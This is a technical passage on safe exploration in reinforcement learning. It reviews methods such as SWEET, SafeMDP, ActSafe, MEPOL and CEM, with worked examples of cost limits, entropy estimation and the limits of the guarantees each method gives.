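Suppose the robot starts in a doorway between two rooms and has to enter one of them. One room is empty, and the other has a floor that is all hazard and that the robot cannot leave. An episode has 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 100. If the robot goes left with probability $q$, its expected cost is about $1{,}000q$ when the hazard is on the left and $1{,}000(1-q)$ when it is on the right. For any $q$, at least one of these is 500 or more, so the robot's first policy breaks the limit in at least one of the two layouts.

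The robot could avoid this by waiting in the doorway, if waiting there were safe. But it would need prior knowledge that waiting is safe, and it would learn nothing about the rooms while it waited.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) states that it is impossible to rule out violations when an agent has no information. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds that a safe starting point is not enough. If safety can change abruptly from one state to the next, an agent cannot use measurements in a safe state to infer whether neighbouring states are safe.

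Every guarantee therefore depends on prior knowledge, which may be a policy that is already safe, a belief about the environment accurate enough to plan a way back, or the assumption that similar states and actions have similar consequences.

### Starting from a safe baseline

Many engineered systems already have a controller that is safe but not especially good, such as a set of cautious driving rules for a car. SWEET, the method of Huang and colleagues, starts from such a baseline policy $\pi^0$. The agent explores without a task reward and learns a model of the environment instead of a policy. It can later use the model to compute a safe policy for whatever task it receives.

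Huang and colleagues scale costs so that no episode's total exceeds 1. A limit of 100 hazard steps in 1,000 then becomes $d = 0.10$. The agent knows the cost of every state and action but not the transition probabilities, so the robot knows which cells are hazards but not exactly where each move will take it. It also knows a margin $\kappa$ such that the baseline's expected cost is at most $d - \kappa$, which is 0.06 if $\kappa = 0.04$.

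The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its data and uses them to estimate the expected cost $\hat{C}(\pi)$ of any policy $\pi$. It also computes a bound $U(\pi)$ on the model's error. For every reward or cost function whose total per episode lies between 0 and 1, the model's prediction for $\pi$ is off by at most $U(\pi)$, with high probability. The bound is large for policies that lead to states and actions the agent has rarely tried. The true expected cost of $\pi$ is therefore at most $\hat{C}(\pi) + U(\pi)$.

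One rule is to allow every policy for which this sum is within the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that there may be no policy that passes this pessimistic test early in exploration, when the errors are large. SWEET falls back on the baseline until the model is good enough.

The agent may also need to try actions that its current policy would never choose. In $t$ of the steps of an episode, it therefore takes a random action with probability $\epsilon_0$. This changes the expected cost by at most $\epsilon_0 t$, so with $\epsilon_0 = 0.005$ and $t = 2$ the agent has to reserve 0.01 of the limit for it. The set of policies that the agent may choose from is

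$$\mathcal{C} = \begin{cases} \{\pi^0\} & \text{if } \hat{C}(\pi^0) + U(\pi^0) \ge d - \epsilon_0 t - \tilde{\kappa}, \\ \{\pi : \hat{C}(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d - \epsilon_0 t\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The slack $\tilde{\kappa}$ makes the test for the baseline stricter than the test for other policies. The sum of the slack and the randomization allowance must be smaller than the margin.

With a slack of 0.02, the baseline's estimated cost plus $U(\pi^0)$ has to be below $0.10 - 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.07$ before the agent may try anything else. Suppose the estimated cost is 0.05. If $U(\pi^0) = 0.03$, the sum is 0.08 and the agent may only run the baseline. Once more data reduce $U(\pi^0)$ to 0.01, the sum is 0.06, and the agent may run any policy whose estimated cost plus $U$ is at most 0.09. The agent stays within the limit in both cases, because the randomized baseline costs at most $0.06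 + 0.01 = 0.07$ and any other allowed policy costs at most $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10$.

Exploration repeats the following steps.

1. The agent runs randomized versions of its current policy, which at first is the baseline.
2. It updates the model and the error bound $U$.
3. It works out the safe set again and picks the policy in it with the largest $U$.
4. It stops when the baseline passes its test and $U$ is below a threshold for every policy in the safe set.

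The agent thus maximizes model uncertainty, whereas CEM maximizes state entropy. In the planning phase, the agent receives a task reward and a cost limit, and this limit may use a different cost function from the one it explored under. Without running any more episodes, it picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost plus $U$ is within the new limit. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent ran while exploring was within the limit, and that the planned policy is safe and within $\epsilon$ of the best return.

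### How the agent learns about policies it may not run

A different limit in the planning phase may allow policies that were too dangerous to run during exploration, so the model has to be accurate for those policies too. SWEET achieves this by letting the agent act dangerously, but only rarely.

Any forbidden policy can be mixed with the baseline, so that the robot follows the forbidden policy in a small share of episodes and the baseline in the rest. (A single policy that randomizes its actions can visit each state as often as this mixture does.) In the example, the baseline scores at most 0.07 and the safe set admits scores up to 0.09. The forbidden policy's estimated cost and its $U$ are each at most 1, so the mixture can use it in about 1% of episodes and stay in the safe set. Huang and colleagues construct $U$ to be concave, so the mixture's uncertainty $U$ is at least the weighted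 average of the two policies' values. Therefore, if no policy in the safe set has a $U$ above 0.0001, no policy at all can have one above 0.01.

This works because the limit applies to the expected cost. Huang and colleagues describe their constraint as holding in each episode, but it limits the expected cost of the policy the agent runs in that episode. SWEET would therefore not suit a robot that must never enter the hazard.

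### What "nearly no additional" leaves out

Huang and colleagues give two versions of SWEET. The tabular version is for environments with few enough states to list, and it does not use the random actions. The low-rank version is for very large sets of states whose transition probabilities depend on $m$ hidden features. The table shows how the number of exploration episodes grows with the horizon $T$, the number of states $n$ and the number of actions $k$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors and assuming a small error $\epsilon$. $\Delta$ is the gap between the exploration limit and the cost of the safest possible policy, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such gap that may occur in either phase.

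| Environment | No cost limits | Cost limits in both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | $\dfrac{T n^2 k}{\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{T n^2 k}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\epsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^2} + \dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ |
| Low-rank | $\dfrac{T^3 m^4 k^2}{\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{T^3 m^4 k^2}{\kappa^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\epsilon^2\Delta^2\Delta_{\min}^2} + \dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ |

Without cost limits, the tabular episode count equals the best earlier result for unconstrained exploration. The low-rank count is far below that of FLAMBE, an earlier unconstrained method, which needs on the order of $T^{22}m^7k^9/\epsilon^{10}$ episodes. Another method, from 2022, needs $T^6m^3k/\epsilon^2$, which is worse for long episodes but better when there are many features or actions.

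So adding safety does not change how the number of episodes grows with the size of the environment, which is what "nearly no additional" means. But the factors that Huang and colleagues count as constants can be very large. Since costs are not negative, $\Delta$ cannot exceed the limit. If $d = 0.10$ in both phases and some policy has no cost, then $\Delta = \Delta_{\min} = 0.10$, and the tabular bound is about $1/(0.1^2 \times 0.1^2) = 10{,}000$ times the unconstrained one. If only exploration has a limit, the factor is 100. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 in 1,000 steps would give factors of about 2.6 million if it applied to both phases and 1,600 if it applied only to exploration. In the low-rank case, a margin of 0.04 multiplies the bound by another 625. These are upper bounds, and an actual agent may need much less data, but the theory does not guarantee that safety requires little extra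 data when the limit is strict. It gives no guarantee at a limit of zero, because the baseline cannot have a margin.

Staying within the limit also depends partly on the assumptions, because a designer has to supply the cost of every state and action, the baseline and a valid figure for its margin. Huang and colleagues suggest that one could obtain a baseline by imitating an expert or by training a policy to reduce its cost. But the second approach is safe only in a simulator or if another safe policy is already available.

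Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the agent has less of this knowledge. Their agent has several objectives, such as speed and energy use, and explores before anyone has decided how to weigh them. It has to learn both the costs and the transitions. It also sees the rewards for all the objectives as it explores, so this is not quite reward-free pre-training. If the agent knows a policy that is strictly within the limits and knows what that policy costs, every policy it runs is safe with high probability. If it knows the policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid all violations. If it knows neither, it first has to find a safe policy by trial and error. In practice, it violates the limits during this initial search, but the total violation stays below a constant however long exploration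 lasts.

### Reward-free exploration that ignores the limit

A method can use reward-free exploration to solve a constrained problem even if the exploration itself is not safe. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) wanted to separate exploration from constraint handling, so that any progress in exploration would carry over to constrained problems. During exploration, the agent observes neither rewards nor costs, so it cannot keep to a cost limit, and the method does not require it to.

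After exploration, the algorithm proceeds in rounds. In each round, it assigns weights to the costs, uses the exploration data to plan a policy for these weights, runs that policy for one episode without checking it first, and shifts the weights towards whatever constraint the episode violated. The algorithm then returns a mixture of the policies from all the rounds, which runs one of them chosen at random. The mixture's expected total costs are within $\epsilon$ of satisfying the constraints, but individual policies in it may violate them by much more.

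Miryoosefi and Jin show that finding a policy that satisfies constraints takes hardly more data than reward-free exploration. With $j$ constraints, the tabular version of their method needs on the order of $\min(j,n)\,T^4nk/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best earlier result except for one factor of $T$. Their result applies to the finished policy, and Huang and colleagues cite the lack of any safety guarantee during exploration as the difference from their own work.

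### Keeping a way back

A robot can also fail by entering a state it cannot leave. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call this assumption impractical for physical systems, where, for example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again.

Their definition of safety uses no cost signal. Imagine that the operator may recall the robot at any time. An exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy that brings the robot home from wherever it is at the recall, with probability at least $\delta$. The prior knowledge is a belief about the environment, in the form of a probability for each way the environment might be. With $P$ for the unknown environment, $\beta$ for the belief, $\tau$ for the recall time, and $\pi_o$ and $\pi_r$ for the outbound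 and return policies, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\left[\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r}(\text{home is reached from } s_\tau)\right] \ge \delta .$$

The return policy has to be the same in every possible environment, because the robot does not know which one it is in. Suppose the robot drops into a pit with an exit on either the left or the right, and it destroys itself if it tries the wrong side. There is a way out in either case, but the robot does not know which side it is on.

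Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Planning with the average of the possible environments is easy, but the result can be badly wrong. For example, if a robot's way home leads through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability, its real chance of returning is one half. In the average environment, the door opens with probability one half on each attempt, so a robot that keeps trying will eventually get home.

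Their solution keeps the average environment but subtracts a correction for each uncertain step,

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\min\left(0,\ P(s'\mid s,a) - \bar{P}(s'\mid s,a)\right)\right],$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average. The result is never higher than the real chance of returning. For the door, $\sigma = -0.5$ per attempt, so the estimated chance $v$ satisfies $v = -0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5v$, which gives $v = 0$. This is safe but too pessimistic. Half the correction would give exactly one half, and Moldovan and Abbeel found in their grid experiments too that the correction was about twice as large as necessary.

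With this stricter condition, planning takes two ordinary steps. The robot first computes the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of returning above $\delta$. It takes one action, updates its belief from its sensor readings, and plans again.

They tested the method on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. A simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. It started with a rough map from orbit and measured the terrain around it as it moved. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced the rover's uncertainty about the heights, measured as the entropy of its belief (not the same as state entropy).

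| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover explored more than twice as much. A safety constraint can therefore increase coverage where some mistakes are permanent, whereas in the four-cell room a stricter limit could only reduce it. Among the constrained rovers, however, the less cautious ones explored more, and a setting of 0.70 allows a 30% chance of being stranded. Even at 0.98, a rover using the average environment without the correction did no better than one with no safety requirement.

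This is a single simulated area. Turchetta and colleagues also note that the method controls risk in each round of planning but not over the whole run, so small risks can add up.

### Smooth safety functions

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could rely on a map, but SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, needs only a few safe states to start from and the assumption that safety changes gradually from state to state. The agent knows exactly where each action leads but not how safe each state is, and it must stay in states whose safety value is above a threshold $h$.

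If the value cannot change by more than $L$ per metre, a measurement at one state also limits how low the value can be at nearby states. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the agent is confident that its current state has a value of at least 0.8, and $L = 0.1$. Every state within three metres is then safe. SafeMDP gets its confidence bounds from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the value at each state together with a standard deviation, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them.

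The agent must also be able to reach a state through safe states and return safely from it to the states already in the set. Among the states that meet all these conditions, the agent looks for those where a good measurement would enlarge the safe set. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of them, takes a measurement there and updates the set.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole region that it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This is a stronger guarantee than SWEET's because it applies to every state the agent visits, not to an average. But the guarantee requires the agent to know the effects of its actions in advance, and the agent never discovers safe areas that it can reach only by crossing unsafe states.

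They also tested SafeMDP on Martian terrain, using an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that did not check for a way back got stuck. Another version, which chose the most uncertain safe measurement whether or not it could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

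The theorem does not cover this run, so the run's safety is an empirical result. Turchetta and colleagues found the theorem's confidence bounds too cautious and used bounds of about 1.4 standard deviations. For a 5% chance of failure over 525 measurements, their formula gives bounds of several hundred standard deviations. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage. The experiment shows that the method can work with much narrower bounds than the theorem requires.

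### Exploring where the model is uncertain

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the agent know the effects of its actions. Its algorithm, ActSafe, works with continuous states and actions. It learns the dynamics (the function that gives the next state for each state and action) and takes the cost function as known. The agent must start with at least one safe policy and know bounds on how fast the dynamics and the cost can change. The dynamics must also be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model.

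At any point the agent has a set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of models that are consistent with its data. It judges safety by the worst of them:

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi,f),$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of $\pi$ if the dynamics are $f$. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ that is already there, meaning that $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$. The distance $D$ bounds how much the cost can rise when the agent switches from one to the other.

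Within the safe set, the agent runs the policy it expects to pass through the states where its predictions are least certain. It learns most there, and as its uncertainty shrinks, the worst case improves and the safe set grows. This phase needs no task reward. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing the task reward under the same pessimistic constraint.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the cost limit. They also prove that after finitely many exploration episodes the agent can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it can reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times. Both results depend on the starting policy. If a much better policy is safe but no chain of safe policies leads to it, the agent will not find it.

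The required amount of exploration also grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. The distance $D$ is equally restrictive. With 1,000 steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 per step and 10 units of cost to spare, a new policy may shift the next state at each step by only about a hundred-thousandth of the standard deviation of the environment's random noise. An agent that expanded its safe set this way would make almost no progress, and As and colleagues acknowledge that the idealized algorithm is hard to implement.

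Their practical version drops $D$. It allows any policy that stays within the limit under every model consistent with the current data. This is still safe if the true dynamics are among those models.

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. The agent explored for ten episodes and then had to plan how to swing the pole up. ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version that used the average prediction instead of the worst case violated the constraint, and so did OPAX, which explores uncertain states without any safety constraint. ActSafe's caution led to lower returns afterwards than either of these methods reached.

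### What survives with neural networks

Gaussian processes become impractical with camera images and millions of data points, so for such tasks ActSafe trains several neural networks to predict what happens next. It uses the disagreement between their predictions to measure uncertainty, and takes the highest cost any of them predicts as the pessimistic cost. It searches for policies with a log-barrier method, which penalizes a policy increasingly steeply as its predicted cost approaches the limit.

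Neither the proof of safety nor the bound on the number of episodes carries over to this version. The safety proof requires the true dynamics to lie within the models' error bounds, and a handful of networks can all be wrong in the same way, especially where they have no data. As and colleagues note that their results extend to other models with reliable error bounds, but they do not show that their networks have such bounds. They describe the high-dimensional version as a heuristic application of the same ideas. It keeps the strategy of exploring where the models disagree while judging safety by the most pessimistic one.

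As and colleagues also do without a safe starting policy. A network with random weights cannot be used to identify which policies are safe, so they allow the agent 200,000 warm-up steps in which unsafe behaviour has no consequences. These steps make up less than 5% of the data in their experiments, and they gave every method in the comparison the same warm-up.

After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three earlier methods, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, in Safety Gym tasks where the Point robot saw its surroundings through a camera. The results are averages over 10 runs. ActSafe still committed some violations, and LAMBDA earned slightly higher returns. In three harder tasks, where the robot received no reward until it succeeded, ActSafe did much better than a version that optimized only the task reward, and exceeded the limit only once.

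As in the corridor, random actions explored too little in a cart-and-pole task with similarly rare rewards. An agent that began with random actions failed to learn a useful model, even though nothing restricted it to safe behaviour. An agent that directed its exploration at uncertainty found a good policy.

The warm-up replaces the baseline that SWEET requires, and As and colleagues envision running it in a controlled or supervised setting where violations do little harm. They also suggest getting the initial safe policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Other researchers learn such safety knowledge from data on earlier tasks.

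## Simulation experiments: training a safe exploration policy

In a simulator, a robot can learn a safe exploration policy by trial and error, without the safe baseline or advance knowledge needed to guarantee safety during training. CEM learns this way, and most of its method comes from MEPOL, an algorithm that maximizes state entropy and ignores costs. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) introduced MEPOL in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*.

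Like most exploration algorithms, MEPOL assumes that the agent can eventually return to any state, and Mutti and colleagues write that this assumption excludes dangerous states. It excludes craters that trap a rover, but not hazards that the rover should avoid even though it can drive through them. MEPOL has no way to penalize the rover for entering these hazards.

### Estimating entropy from distances

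Since the robot cannot count visits in a continuous room, MEPOL and CEM look at how closely the visited states lie together. Suppose the robot has visited $N$ states, and let $R_i$ be the distance from state $s_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them. A ball of radius $R_i$ around $s_i$ contains $k$ of the other states, a share of about $k/N$. If $V_i$ is the volume of this ball, the density of visits around $s_i$ is about $k/(N V_i)$. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which gives the *k-nearest-neighbour estimator*

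$$\hat{H}_k = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{k}{N V_i} + \ln k - \Psi(k) .$$

The last two terms correct a bias, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function. The correction is 0.13 for $k = 4$ and 0.01 for $k = 50$.

For example, if 1,000 positions evenly cover a room of 4 by 4 metres and $k = 4$, a typical ball has an area of 0.064 square metres and a radius of 14 cm, and the entropy is $\ln 16 = 2.77$. If the robot stays within a square with half-metre sides, the radius is 1.8 cm and the entropy is $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$.

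Entropy can be negative here because a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. Zero has no special meaning, since measuring the room in centimetres instead of metres would add 9.2 to both results. Entropies are therefore only comparable within one environment and one choice of units. The number of dimensions $p$ also matters, because $V_i$ grows as $R_i^p$. Reducing every distance by 10% lowers the estimate by 0.2 in two dimensions but by 3.8 in 36. In Yang and Spaan's plots for their two most complex environments, the entropies lie roughly between $-30$ and 0, judging by the axes.

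### Reusing episodes for a slightly different policy

Once the agent has changed its policy, the states it collected no longer show where the policy leads. Running new episodes after every small change would be slow, so MEPOL reweights the old ones. Let $\theta'$ be the parameters of the policy that collected the data and $\theta$ those of the changed policy. A state that the robot reached after actions $a_0, \dots, a_t$ gets a weight proportional to

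$$\prod_{z=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_z\mid s_z)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a_z\mid s_z)} .$$

The weight is large if the new policy is more likely to take those actions. This technique, *importance weighting*, needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out.

After scaling the weights to sum to 1, MEPOL adds up the weights of the $k$ neighbours of $s_i$. This sum, $W_i$, takes the place of the share $k/N$:

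$$\hat{H}_k(\theta\mid\theta') = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{W_i}{k}\ln\frac{W_i}{V_i} + \ln k - \Psi(k) .$$

If the two policies are the same, every $W_i$ equals $k/N$ and the formula reduces to the previous one.

Because the weight is a product, small changes accumulate. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each of the 500 actions in an episode, the last state's weight is about 145 times what it was. A few episodes then dominate the estimate. Mutti and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate depends on how much the weights vary. MEPOL limits this problem by using a *trust region*. It stops changing the policy when the new distribution of states is too far from the old one, then collects new episodes. It measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which it estimates from the same sums $W_i$.

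They compared MEPOL with MaxEnt, an earlier method that fits an explicit density to the visited states. To avoid judging MEPOL only by the quantity it maximizes, they also divided a two-dimensional part of the state space into cells and computed the ordinary entropy over the cells. For a simulated four-legged robot, this entropy was 3.67 with MEPOL, 1.92 with MaxEnt and 1.86 with random actions. For a humanoid, the figures were 1.92, 0.96 and 0.84. MaxEnt did little better than random actions on these robots, which suggests that avoiding an explicit density helps when states have many dimensions.

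### How CEM adds the cost limit

CEM keeps MEPOL's estimator and trust region and adds a safety weight $\omega$. Each round of training, or *epoch*, has five steps.

1. The agent runs 20 episodes with its current policy $\theta'$ and records the states, actions and costs.
2. It adjusts $\omega$ in proportion to the difference between the average undiscounted cost of these episodes and the limit $d$, but never lowers it below zero.
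3. It estimates the *cost advantage* $A^c(s,a)$ of each action it took. This is the difference between the discounted future cost after that action and the average for the policy in that state. Turning towards a hazard has a positive cost advantage, and turning away has a negative one.
4. It computes the loss
$$J(\theta) = -\hat{H}_k(\theta\mid\theta') + \omega\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid s)}\,A^c(s,a)\right]$$
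and reduces it by gradient descent, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\nabla J(\theta)$, which makes the entropy higher and the cost lower. It repeats this step up to 30 times, or until the policy reaches the edge of the trust region.
5. It discards the episodes and starts again with the new policy.

(The pseudo-code in Yang and Spaan's paper has a plus sign in the update of $\theta$. Because $J$ is a loss, that update would lower the entropy and raise the cost, so the plus sign must be a misprint.)

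The safety weight can rise much faster than it falls, because a policy's average cost can exceed the limit $d$ by a large amount but can be at most $d$ below it. In one environment, the limit is 0.5 and the weight's step size is 0.01. An epoch with an average cost of 10.5 raises the weight by 0.1, while an epoch with no cost lowers it by only 0.005, so it takes 20 epochs with no cost to undo that increase. A dangerous start can therefore leave the agent overcautious for a long time. This applies to any method that adjusts a safety weight in this way.

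### The environments and the competing methods

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five environments, with ten runs in each. The table gives the settings from Yang's thesis. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so the last column is also the average share of steps that are allowed to be unsafe.

| Environment | Numbers in the state | What to avoid | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Limit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
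| BasicNav | 2 | A hazard in the centre | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far left | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| CartPole | 4 | Leaving a permitted stretch of track | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| PointGoal | 36 | Hazards and a vase | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| CarButton | 56 | Wrong buttons, hazards and gremlins | 500 | 25 | 5% |

PointGoal and CarButton are custom Safety Gym environments. They use the usual limit of 25 per episode, but their episodes are half the usual length, so the limit is twice as loose per step.

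MEPOL served as the comparison without safety. The other two competitors were versions of SAC-Lagrangian, which combines soft actor-critic with a safety weight. It looks for a policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t - \alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \omega c_t\right)\right] .$$

The middle term rewards policy entropy, and $\alpha$ is its weight, set to 0.2 in these experiments. The algorithm trains neural networks called critics to predict the future reward and cost of each action, then makes actions with good predicted outcomes more likely. It adjusts $\omega$ according to whether the policy meets the limit, as CEM does. It also stores up to a million steps of past experience and keeps learning from them, which CEM does not do.

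Without a task, $r_t$ is zero, so the first version's objective included only policy entropy and cost. A robot in an open area can keep entropy high and cost low by acting randomly where it is. Random actions are risky near a hazard, so this objective encourages the robot to stay away from hazards but not to cross the room. The second version added an intrinsic reward for novelty, $r(s) = \ln(\lVert s - s_k\rVert + 1)$, where $s_k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$.

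### Which methods explored, and which were safe

MEPOL explored widely in all five environments but exceeded the cost limit. Heat maps of its final policies in BasicNav, MountainCar and CartPole show that it visited both dangerous and safe areas. Both versions of SAC-Lagrangian ended with safe policies. They also increased their state entropy considerably in MountainCar and CartPole, but failed to explore well in BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton. The novelty reward generally helped, but not enough to make them explore well in those three environments. CEM was the only method that both explored well and ended with a policy within the limit in every environment, and its heat maps show visits spread over the safe areas.

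Yang and Spaan report these results as learning curves, heat maps and verbal comparisons, with no table of final entropies and costs. The ranking is clear, but they do not quantify how much the cost limit reduced coverage. The curves show averages over ten runs, so some individual runs may have ended above the limit.

### Does the advantage come from state entropy?

Yang and Spaan attribute SAC-Lagrangian's poor coverage to its objective. That fits the corridor example, but the two methods also differ in other ways. CEM learns only from new episodes and takes steps within a trust region, while SAC-Lagrangian learns from stored experience. Their networks also differed in size, according to Yang's thesis. In the three simpler environments, CEM's policy network had two layers of 300 units and SAC-Lagrangian's had two layers of 32. In PointGoal and CarButton the sizes were closer, with layers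 of 400 and 300 units for CEM and two layers of 256 for SAC-Lagrangian, yet SAC-Lagrangian still explored little. Network size therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it is due to state entropy.

Comparing the two versions of SAC-Lagrangian is fairer, because they differ only in the novelty reward, which usually raised state entropy. Yang's thesis includes a similar test from his work with colleagues on guides. In two navigation environments with fixed layouts, a safe exploration policy trained on policy entropy alone stayed within a limited area. The same algorithm covered a larger area when a distance-based bonus was added. In both comparisons, rewarding the agent for where it goes, as well as for random actions, improved its coverage.

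In MountainCar and CartPole, maximizing policy entropy alone also markedly increased state entropy, so it seems to be a poor substitute for maximizing state entropy mainly when the robot has to travel far or around obstacles to find new states. A stricter test would run the same algorithm and networks once with each objective, and measure coverage on a grid, as Mutti and colleagues did.

### Violations during training

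CEM raises the safety weight only after running episodes that exceed the cost limit, so the agent is not safe during training. In Yang's plots of CEM with different settings in BasicNav, the cost axes extend to between 250 and 400 per episode. The limit is 10, so some policies early in training must have far exceeded it.

Training in PointGoal also takes 5 million steps (500 epochs of 20 episodes with 500 steps each). Even if every policy had met the limit exactly, 250,000 of these steps could have been unsafe. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but it would rule the method out on a real robot unless unsafe events were as harmless as crossing a line on the floor.

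A smaller trust region does not solve the problem. In BasicNav, Yang found that it made the agent very slow to become safe, although the final policy was just as good. A larger trust region made training unstable and could cause exploration to collapse suddenly.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

Yang varied $k$ from 25 to 100 in BasicNav and saw hardly any effect on exploration or safety. Mutti and colleagues also found that $k$ had little effect in MountainCar. Neither experiment included a robot with dozens of sensor readings.

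The estimator treats the visited states as independent samples, but consecutive states of a moving robot are close together. Yang and Spaan acknowledge this and report that the estimator works satisfactorily when $k$ and the number of episodes are large enough. But they used $k = 4$ in every environment except BasicNav, where they used 50. With $k = 4$, the nearest neighbours of a state may be the two steps before it and the two after it. The estimate then partly measures how far the robot moves per step, so the robot could raise it by driving faster over the same ground. A large $k$ makes this less likely but blurs small details, such as a narrow gap between two hazards.

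Yang also varied the discount factor for costs, from 0.1 to 0.99, again with little effect. Even a factor of 0.1, at which a cost two steps away counts for only 1%, is enough in BasicNav because the state consists only of a position. The robot has no momentum to carry it into the hazard, so it needs to look only one step ahead. A car that needs several steps to brake would probably be more sensitive to the discount factor.

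### Choosing the horizon

The horizon $T$ determines what counts as good coverage. Mutti and colleagues trained policies for different horizons in a simulated building with four rooms. A policy trained for 200 steps concentrated on places it could reach easily, because it had no time to cover all the rooms evenly. It still covered the building poorly when they ran it for longer. For a humanoid on open ground, policies trained for a short horizon still explored well over a longer one.

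In BasicNav, Yang found that a short horizon slowed down learning to explore, while a long one made it harder to be safe. If the limit is 10 steps in the hazard per episode, the robot may spend 2.5% of its time there when episodes have 400 steps but only 0.6% when they have 1,600. A developer who lengthens the horizon therefore has to decide whether to raise the limit too.

Yang and Spaan recommend matching the horizon to that of the later task. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to know something about the task before pre-training starts.

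### Choosing which parts of the state to cover

A robot's state usually includes its position, speed, heading and joint angles, and spreading visits evenly over all of them may not be useful. For the four-legged robot, Mutti and colleagues computed the entropy over only the 7 of the state's 29 numbers that give the position and orientation of its body. For the humanoid, they used 24 of 47. They left out velocities because these had sudden spikes and because more variety in speed can mean less variety in position. The policies still received the full state as input.

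MEPOL can work without leaving out state features, and it still increased entropy over all 200 dimensions of an extended grid environment. The choice of features does affect which later tasks become easier. When the robot had to travel away from its starting point, pre-training a policy to cover only horizontal positions helped more than pre-training it to cover height and body orientation as well. A developer who chooses the features is therefore guessing what the later task will be.

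CEM treats all the numbers in the state equally. Yang names this as a limitation because it may make training less efficient and may not reflect what matters for the task. In PointGoal, 24 of the 36 numbers are lidar readings, eight each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. The layout changes between episodes, so these readings vary even if the robot stays where it is, and part of the measured entropy does not come from exploration. Units also matter, because in a Euclidean distance a reading that varies by 20 counts for far more than one that varies by 1.

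Pre-training "without a task" can still involve information about the task. In PointGoal, the robot receives no reward for reaching the goal, but its lidar detects the goal during pre-training, and the entropy objective rewards the robot for varying its position relative to the goal.

With camera images, distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how close two places are. Mutti and colleagues expect image-based environments to need a learned representation of the state. Yang agrees, but warns that combining representation learning with a cost limit would make training more complex and less stable.

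### Learning from old episodes

CEM discards its episodes after every epoch because importance weighting is reliable only for policies close to the one that collected them. Some methods instead store all their episodes and reward the agent for reaching states that are far from their neighbours in the store. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, point out that this maximizes the entropy of the stored data, which may differ from that of the policy. For example, if a robot explored the left half of a room last week and visits only the right half now, its stored data cover the whole room evenly even though its current policy covers only half. SAC-Lagrangian's novelty reward may have the same defect if it takes its neighbours from stored experience.

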